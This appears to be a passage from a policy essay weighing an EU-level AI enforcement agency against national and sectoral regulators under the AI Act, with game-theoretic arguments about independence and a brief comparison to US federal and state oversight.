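The same paper acknowledges that an independent AI Office could become isolated from other EU bodies, or could reduce its workload by accepting only "pure AI" and leaving tools that mix AI with ordinary software to others. Almost every recruitment tool is such a mixture. In case the agency drifts from the Commission's aims, the paper proposes keeping overlapping units in the Commission, but this would spread scarce experts more thinly. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to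 Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### The case for national and sectoral supervisors

Most governments have chosen to use their existing regulators. Of the 19 member states that had named or proposed their authorities by early 2026, nearly all divided the work among several sectoral regulators, according to interface, a think tank. Only Poland and Lithuania chose a single body, and Poland created a new one.

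The main argument for this approach is expertise. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), a submission about Ireland's choices, notes that a distributed system may give better access to knowledge of each sector but make coordination harder. Novelli and colleagues add that banking supervisors had years of experience with machine-learning models before the AI Act. The hospital case strongly supports this argument because a health regulator would understand the misuse much sooner than an expert on language models.

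The argument is weaker for the recruitment tools, because knowing how employers hire does not give an authority access to the model. Twelve countries would each need experts who can test a model. Parisini and Dervishaj (2025), in *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*, point out that public authorities must compete with better-paying companies for such experts. They also expect coordination to be hardest when a decision is urgent or when authorities see the same system differently.

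National governments could combine the two kinds of expertise in a "competence center", as Novelli and colleagues recommend. An existing regulator would host lawyers, computer scientists and others, who would form teams for particular cases. The center would resemble a joint team within one country and give a central supervisor a capable partner there. Small states might struggle to staff such a center.

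Some critics want common methods instead of new powers. The Recursive's *Two banks, one AI model, two entirely different regulatory headaches* describes two hypothetical large banks that use the same foundation model to detect money laundering. It argues for a shared way of assessing such systems across the SSM, without another layer of regulation. A common method would be an easy, useful step that makes the banks' results comparable. But if the model caused both banks to fail the same test, someone would still need the power to make the developer fix it.

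Data protection authorities have raised a different objection to central supervision. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* summarises their warning that giving the AI Office exclusive powers could leave national authorities unable to act when the Office does not. In the earlier arithmetic, exclusivity removes the second attempt at correcting a fault. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they also acknowledged benefits of centralisation.

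Two supervisors with power over the same system could give a firm contradictory orders. Making the national authority's power a fallback would reduce that risk, since the authority could act only after the AI Office had declined a case or missed a deadline. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that members of the Parliament wanted something similar for AI on very large platforms. The final law instead made the AI Office's competence exclusive.

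### The case for one EU agency

While Parliament was debating the original proposal for the Act, the two members leading its work suggested an independent EU AI Office with its own staff and funding. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency* supported this partly because such a body could help small firms. PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook* reported that conservative members had resisted an agency because of its cost.

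*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) sets out the most detailed recent plan. Zenner runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and Koomen is an independent analyst. They count 315 EU-level bodies that help carry out 171 digital laws. They also think the conflict between the Commission's roles as enforcer and negotiator does harm. For example, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after the United States threatened tariffs.

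The proposal begins with a coordination forum in 2027, followed by a Digital Enforcement Agency under the EU's 2028–2034 budget and eventually treaty changes. The agency would enforce the rules on AI, large platforms and some uses of data. Lawmakers would convert the existing European Health and Digital Executive Agency to avoid creating a new body. The Commission would still decide which companies come under the strictest rules, while the agency would investigate and fine them.

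The agency would have a wide remit, but national authorities would keep domestic cases and joint teams would supervise the designated companies, so the plan has much in common with the joint-team design. The recruitment tools might still reach the agency as a cross-border case. Zenner and Koomen plan for 450 to 500 staff, at ten per designated company in each field. At that ratio, the 40 small firms would require another 400 people, so the agency could realistically supervise the model but not every tool.

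Zenner and Koomen also describe a proposal from CERRE for a European Digital Agency paired with consolidated national regulators, modeled on the SSM. They note that CERRE's members include companies the agency would supervise, which is a reason to read the proposal carefully but does not show that the design is wrong. If such an agency selected firms by size, the 40 recruitment firms would remain with national regulators, and the agency would still need some way to connect their cases.

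Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) uses a simple game to explain why independence might help against foreign pressure. In the game, the EU gains from enforcing a rule against an American company, and the United States loses. A trade war would hurt both sides and would cost the EU more than it gains from enforcement. If the United States is certain to impose tariffs whenever the EU enforces, enforcement leaves the EU worse off, so a Commission that can choose will not enforce.

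An independent agency changes the American choice. If the agency enforces the rules whatever happens, the United States loses L without tariffs and L + D_US with them, so retaliation only adds to American losses. If L is 3 and D_US is 4, for example, tariffs would raise the American loss from 3 to 7.

The game assumes foreign governments believe they cannot influence the agency. They might instead press EU lawmakers to weaken the law or cut the agency's budget. Bruegel itself notes that the United States threatened Britain in January 2026 over an investigation by its communications regulator, which the British government does not control. The evidence on independence is also mixed. A study of competition authorities in 30 countries found that formally independent ones had a better reputation for quality, but other research found no benefit where governments kept some political control in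 practice.

Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the rules on online platforms but not yet for the AI Act, because AI law is still changing quickly. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and by November 2025 the Commission was already proposing to amend the Act. Moving the enforcers to an agency would deprive the Commission of people who know what needs changing. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant parts of the Act will have been in force for two years by the time the agency they propose starts work. The Act requires the Commission to assess the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and the need for an EU agency by August 2029.

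This dispute is mainly about who should exercise powers the Commission already has. Bruegel explicitly leaves aside how the EU and its member states should divide enforcement. The case for independence is therefore a reason to consider moving the AI Office out of the Commission, but it does little to justify taking supervision of the hospital or the recruitment firms away from national authorities.

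Political resistance would probably be strong in any case. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Brussels and national capitals have been reluctant to give up powers, and that member states do not want to pay for a costly new body. Joint teams and a register of models would require smaller changes, although national authorities would still have to provide the staff.

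### The division of work in the United States

The American federal government has concentrated on the most advanced models, while states have made many of the rules for using AI. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the government also forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it does not rely only on developers' cooperation. Among the states, Illinois amended its civil rights law in 2024 to cover employers whose AI discriminates in recruitment, and California passed a law in 2025 requiring developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Some states can therefore act on both models and their uses, which the EU mostly assigns to different levels of government. But if federal testers found a fault that affected recruitment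 tools, an Illinois official investigating one of those tools would have no obvious way to learn of it.
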